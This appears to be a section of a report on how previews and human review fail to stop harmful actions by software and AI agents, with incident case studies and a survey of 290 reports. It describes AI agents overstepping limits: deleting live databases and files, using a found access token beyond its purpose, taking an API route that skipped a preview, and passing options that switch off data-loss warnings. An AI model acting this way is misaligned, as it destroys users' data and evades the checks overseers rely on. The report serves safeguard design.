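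The evidence supports the first half of this objection better than the second. Every study here found that people miss many errors, but none followed reviewers long enough to show their skills declining. Over the short term the programmers improved, fixing 28% of the silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The improvement may have come from practice with the tasks, but it suggests that reviewers can learn if somebody tells them what they missed. In ordinary work, a reviewer who approves a harmful change may never hear that it caused harm.

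Mitchell and colleagues would keep human review, but they want developers to add deliberate pauses at important moments and design displays that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and give them enough hands-on work to keep their skills. These measures slow the work down, which is partly why companies adopt agents without them.

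One reply to the objection is that imperfect review still prevents harm. The programmers fixed 39% of the silent faults, and the Magentic-UI users rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Without a reviewer, those errors would have gone through unless another check caught them. This reply is stronger for decisions that depend on what the user wants or knows than for routine permission prompts, where people caught few of the problems and a program caught most of them.

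The other reply is that approval assigns responsibility. A named person agreed to the change, so somebody has a reason to look carefully and can explain the decision later. But this is fair only if that person had a reasonable chance of seeing the harm. One of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study accepted code after running the tests, despite not understanding all of it. Someone who approves a long script in five seconds, for the sixtieth time that day, is in a worse position to notice a problem. Holding that person responsible protects the company that designed the prompt more than it protects the data.

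An employer can test whether its reviewers catch errors by occasionally planting a harmful plan that is blocked from running and counting how many reviewers reject it. Telling reviewers the result afterwards would also give them feedback that ordinary approvals lack.

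## Incidents in which a preview was missing, wrong or ignored

The seven accidents below show how previews fail outside planted tests, which measure how reviewers react to harm that somebody designed. For each accident, it helps to ask whether there was a preview, which of the five conditions failed, and whether an accurate preview would have stopped the harm. Three happened to large companies before AI agents were common. The other four involved agents, and three of those are each known mainly or entirely from one person's account.

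### A correct script with the wrong identifiers

In April 2022 Atlassian, which sells project management software, deleted 883 customer sites by mistake. Its engineers had meant to remove an old add-on called Insight from those sites. According to Atlassian (2022), the team that requested the removal supplied the identifiers of the sites instead of the identifiers of the add-on's copies. The deletion program accepted both kinds and did not warn which kind it had received.

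The script had passed three checks:

- Colleagues reviewed it. They looked at which function it called and how, but not at what the identifiers referred to.
- Engineers ran it in a test environment. The identifiers didn't exist there, so the test couldn't show that they were wrong.
- Engineers ran it on 30 real sites, where it removed only the add-on. That list dated from before the misunderstanding and had the right identifiers.

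The next run used the new list and deleted all 883 sites in 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, because the script used a standard deletion procedure. The first customer complaint arrived eight minutes into the run. If the script worked at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then. Some customers waited 14 days to get their sites back, partly because Atlassian could restore one site but had no automated way to restore hundreds. No customer lost more than five minutes of data.

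The checks did not meet the faithful condition, since none of them showed what this script would do with this list. The 30 clean runs were good evidence about the script but did not test the new identifiers. An accurate preview would almost certainly have stopped the deletion, because it would have shown "delete entire site" next to a customer's name when the engineers expected to remove an add-on. A simple count would not have helped, because the number of deletions, 883, matched what the engineers expected.

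TechRadar reported that the script also had a mode that only marked data for deletion. Atlassian's main remedy was to require this kind of recoverable deletion in all its systems.

### A changed procedure and a faulty audit

On 25 January 2023 a Microsoft engineer was adding capacity in Madrid to the company's worldwide network. LeanIX's *Service Disruption in all regions* (2023) reproduces Microsoft's review of what went wrong. Microsoft requires engineers to test the procedure for such a change in a network emulator and then in a laboratory, document the tests and a plan for undoing the change, and then apply the change to one router at a time. Microsoft had revised this procedure to fix earlier problems but had not repeated the tests.

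The revised version included a command that clears a router's map of the network. On routers from two manufacturers, the command affects only the router that receives it. On a third manufacturer's routers, it makes every connected router recalculate its map. Customers around the world had slow or broken connections, and the network took about an hour and 40 minutes to restore all its routes.

The engineer ran a different procedure from the one Microsoft had tested, so the bound condition failed. Testing the new version would probably have revealed the problem if the emulator reproduced the third manufacturer's behaviour, but it may not have done so. Microsoft had already looked for commands with global effects on this router model and missed this one, and an emulator built on the same assumptions would not have reproduced its effect. A test on one isolated laboratory router would not have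 revealed the problem either.

The change began on a single router in Madrid, but the damage spread from it to the others. Monitoring alerted other engineers within five minutes. Nobody told the engineer in charge of the change, who performed the same operation on a second Madrid router 33 minutes after the first. Starting with one router could have prevented this repetition if the engineer had known about the alert.

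Facebook has published much less about its outage of October 2021. DatacenterDynamics quotes the company's explanation that a command meant to assess the capacity of its main network disconnected all its data centres. A program that audits such commands should have stopped it but had a bug. The outage lasted about seven hours and was harder to repair because employees were locked out of their offices.

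The company declined to give Communications of the ACM more details of the audit program. The bug may have made the program miscalculate the command's effects (a failure of faithfulness) or allow a command whose effects it had calculated correctly (a failure of judgement). An engineer who saw an accurate preview would probably have stopped the command, since nobody would knowingly disconnect every data centre to measure capacity.

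### A preview and a test copy that did the damage

In two of the agent cases, the harm came from a step that should have been safe. One involved Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure. Programmers store each set of changes in a file called a migration. According to Prisma's *diff*, the command `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of a database's structure and prints the changes needed to get from one to the other. If one version is a folder of past migrations, Prisma erases a scratch database, called the shadow database, without asking for confirmation, then replays the migrations there to find out what structure they produce.

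In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal website and let it repair problems by itself. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address as the shadow address. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild the structure from an outdated folder of migrations. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

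AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) traces this story to one Reddit user, but there is better evidence for how the accident happened. Prisma's documentation warns that using the real database's address for the shadow database might delete all the real database's data. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi reports making the same error with the same command and doesn't mention an agent. That user had no backups, and an automated reply from the hosting company said the company couldn't restore the data.

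The preview failed the harmless condition because producing it destroyed the data, so its accuracy made no difference. A notice naming the database and its contents before the erasure might have prevented the accident. Antipov's recommendation to do a dry run before dangerous commands is good general advice, but this agent was already running something close to one.

Prisma removed the shadow address from this command in version 7, though users can still set one in a configuration file. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) says that version 8 compares two recorded versions of the structure without connecting to any database, so it has no database to erase.

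In the other accident, in September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). Ten of the 11 repair tasks went well. The last required the agent to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folder links that pointed to the developer's live files. The agent wrote its own clean-up script, which failed to recognise the links (*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*). The script followed them and deleted about 55,550 files. About 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, and 48,218 were live.

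The script also destroyed the file contents stored in the project's Git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. Again, the story rests on one developer's Reddit post, since deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) both reported the post.

The test copy broke the harmless condition because it contained links to the original files. Even an accurate list of deletions might not have saved them, because a live file reached through a link has a path inside the test folder, such as `mirror\prices\2019.csv`. The developer could have read 55,550 such paths and concluded that the agent was clearing out the test copy, as planned. To be useful, the preview would have had to show each file's actual location or compare the number of deletions with the 7,300 files the copy was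 supposed to contain.

Tests of safeguards can go wrong in a similar way. During a test of deletion safeguards in August 2026, Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory, the kind of data the safeguards were meant to protect, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

### A list that nobody read in time

Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering, lost his course platform on 26 February 2026. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata, he explains that he was adding a second website to the platform's Terraform configuration to save a few dollars a month, although Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate.

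Grigorev had recently changed computers and left Terraform's state, its record of existing objects, on the old one. With an empty record, Terraform planned to build everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He realised something was wrong, but Claude Code was running without permission checks and had already begun to carry out the plan.

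Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates it had just created, and to show him a list first. He then fetched the old record. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, where it replaced the new one, so the record now listed the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice. When the agent suggested finishing the job with `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the record, he thought this sensible because he believed the record listed only the duplicates.

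Terraform deleted the network, the servers and the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table. Amazon's cloud service deleted the nightly backups along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake alone only made Terraform create too many resources. The deletion happened because the record changed between Grigorev's decision and the command, so the fresh condition failed. The judged condition also failed. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for an answer, but by Grigorev's account the agent used automatic approval.

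If Terraform had waited for approval, an accurate preview would very probably have let Grigorev prevent the deletion, since he had recognised a wrong plan from its length alone an hour earlier. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control, because he hadn't known that deleting the database would also delete its backups, and a list of the objects Terraform manages might not have shown this.

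### A route around the preview

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single request to Railway, the hosting provider. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the account of the company's founder, Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when it hit a credentials problem and decided to delete a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

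Railway had a preview for such changes, but the agent didn't use it. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that Railway's web dashboard lets users review staged changes before deploying them and gives them 48 hours to reverse a deletion. The agent sent its request to an older API that offered neither. Deleting the volume and the backups stored with it took nine seconds.

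Crane writes that customers had no way to limit a token's powers. Railway's Abdelwahab says that they could limit a token to a single project, but concedes that the token page didn't make this obvious. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the request needed no confirmation.

The five conditions apply only to previewed actions, and this deletion had no preview, so none of them failed. The agent later told Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but if this one is correct, a notice that the live system used the volume would have corrected the guess. However, only the agent would have read the notice unless Railway also required a person to confirm the deletion.

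Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported, and extended the 48-hour delay to requests like this one. Crane also mentions an earlier failure in December 2025, when an agent deleted files after a user had told it to run nothing. A Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in how the program enforced plan mode.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Preview or check | What failed | Would an accurate preview have stopped it? |
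|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | Audit program with a bug | Faithful or judged | Probably |
| Atlassian, 2022 | Script review, test, 30 real sites | Faithful | Almost certainly |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Tests of an earlier procedure | Bound | Probably, if it covered the whole network |
| Grigorev, February 2026 | A list, approved automatically | Fresh and judged | Yes, if Terraform had waited |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | None on the agent's route | No preview | Only if the agent or a person had to heed it |
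| Prisma user, July 2026 | The harmful command was a preview | Harmless | No, unless it came before the erasure |
| Test copy, September 2026 | A test copy linked to live files | Harmless | Only if it showed the files' real locations |

In the three older cases, a more accurate preview would probably have been enough. In the agent cases, accuracy was rarely the main problem. Grigorev's agent could act before he had finished reading, and PocketOS's agent could choose a route that had no preview. A preview protects against such an agent only if something outside the agent forces it to wait.

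Madden describes a related weakness in database tools. When a warning blocks a command, the error message often names the option that turns the warning off, and the agent uses it. Passing an older option of this kind, such as `--accept-data-loss`, approved any losses the command caused. In Prisma 8, passing the equivalent option approves only the destructive operations listed in the current plan. Madden is promoting his company's product, but the change does make the approval match the command's effects more closely.

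In several of these incidents, somebody intended the operation but it hit the wrong target. Atlassian meant to delete something, and Grigorev meant to destroy the duplicates. A preview that names only the operation doesn't help with this kind of mistake. Listing the target's contents may not help either, because people build test databases to resemble live ones. If both databases have the same 22 tables, a list of tables looks right whichever one the agent is about to erase. The number of real users or the time of the last order would distinguish the two better.

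Checking the number of operations in a preview is useful when the reviewer knows how many to expect. A rule that stopped any clean-up of more than 8,000 files would have caught the September accident, and a limit of ten new resources would have caught Grigorev's first faulty plan. But checking the count won't expose the wrong operations if their number is right, as with Atlassian's 883 deletions.

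The severity of the final losses depended more on backups than on previews. Atlassian, Grigorev and PocketOS recovered their data because a copy had survived, though in two of those cases the customer couldn't see it. The Prisma user had no backups and didn't recover the data. Atlassian and Railway responded by making deletions reversible, which protects customers even when a reviewer approves the wrong target.

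### The survey of 290 reports

Individual cases can't show whether such failures are typical. The broadest collection so far comes from Zhong and colleagues, who gathered 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files before they designed YoloFS. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, so they don't include the last three cases in the table. They came from these places:

| Source | Reports |
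|---|---|
| Issues on GitHub | 205 |
| Social media | 31 |
| Product forums | 25 |
| Blog posts | 18 |
| The National Vulnerability Database, a US list of security flaws | 11 |

Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They sorted the remaining 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

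Among the incidents and exploits where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. Most agents carried on regardless, but users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, later in 10%, and never in 8%.

The group also looked for causes in all 290 reports, and a report could have several. The program that runs the agent's commands contributed to 218, the model to 168, and the user's review to 105, or 36%. Most of those 105 involved automatic approval, where a better display would have made no difference.

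A preview of effects would expose some of the model's errors well. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell interprets that character as the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder instead. A list of the files to be deleted would look alarming, even though the command itself looks almost right.

### What incident reports can't show

The survey can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many of their sessions went well. It can't be used to rank products either. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Gemini in 32, but that may only be because Claude Code had more users, or users more inclined to file public complaints.

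Public complaints also overrepresent harm that somebody noticed and thought worth describing. The survey includes the 8% of cases that users never noticed only because security researchers reported them, and silent leaks are probably more common than that. A company that loses a customer database has good reasons to keep quiet. The survey also excludes destruction that users requested, so it provides little evidence about people who ask for the wrong thing, as Atlassian's engineers did.

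The most misleading gap in accident reports is that they leave out the harm that previews prevented. Someone who read only these reports could easily conclude that previews don't work. Suppose 20 companies use previews and one doesn't. Each faces 100 harmful actions a year, and the previews stop 90% of them. The 20 companies still have 20 × 10 = 200 accidents a year, while the other company has 100, so two-thirds of the accidents happen despite a preview.

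Hindsight also affects judgments about whether a preview would have helped. A reader who knows that Atlassian deleted whole sites will look first at the identifiers, but an engineer approving a routine clean-up doesn't have that hint. The "probably" and "almost certainly" answers in the table may therefore overstate how much previews would have helped.

Companies could collect better evidence by recording which plans their reviewers reject and why. Some of those plans would have been harmless, and testing them on a copy of the system could often show which. The rest would have caused accidents, and no public collection of incidents includes these near misses.
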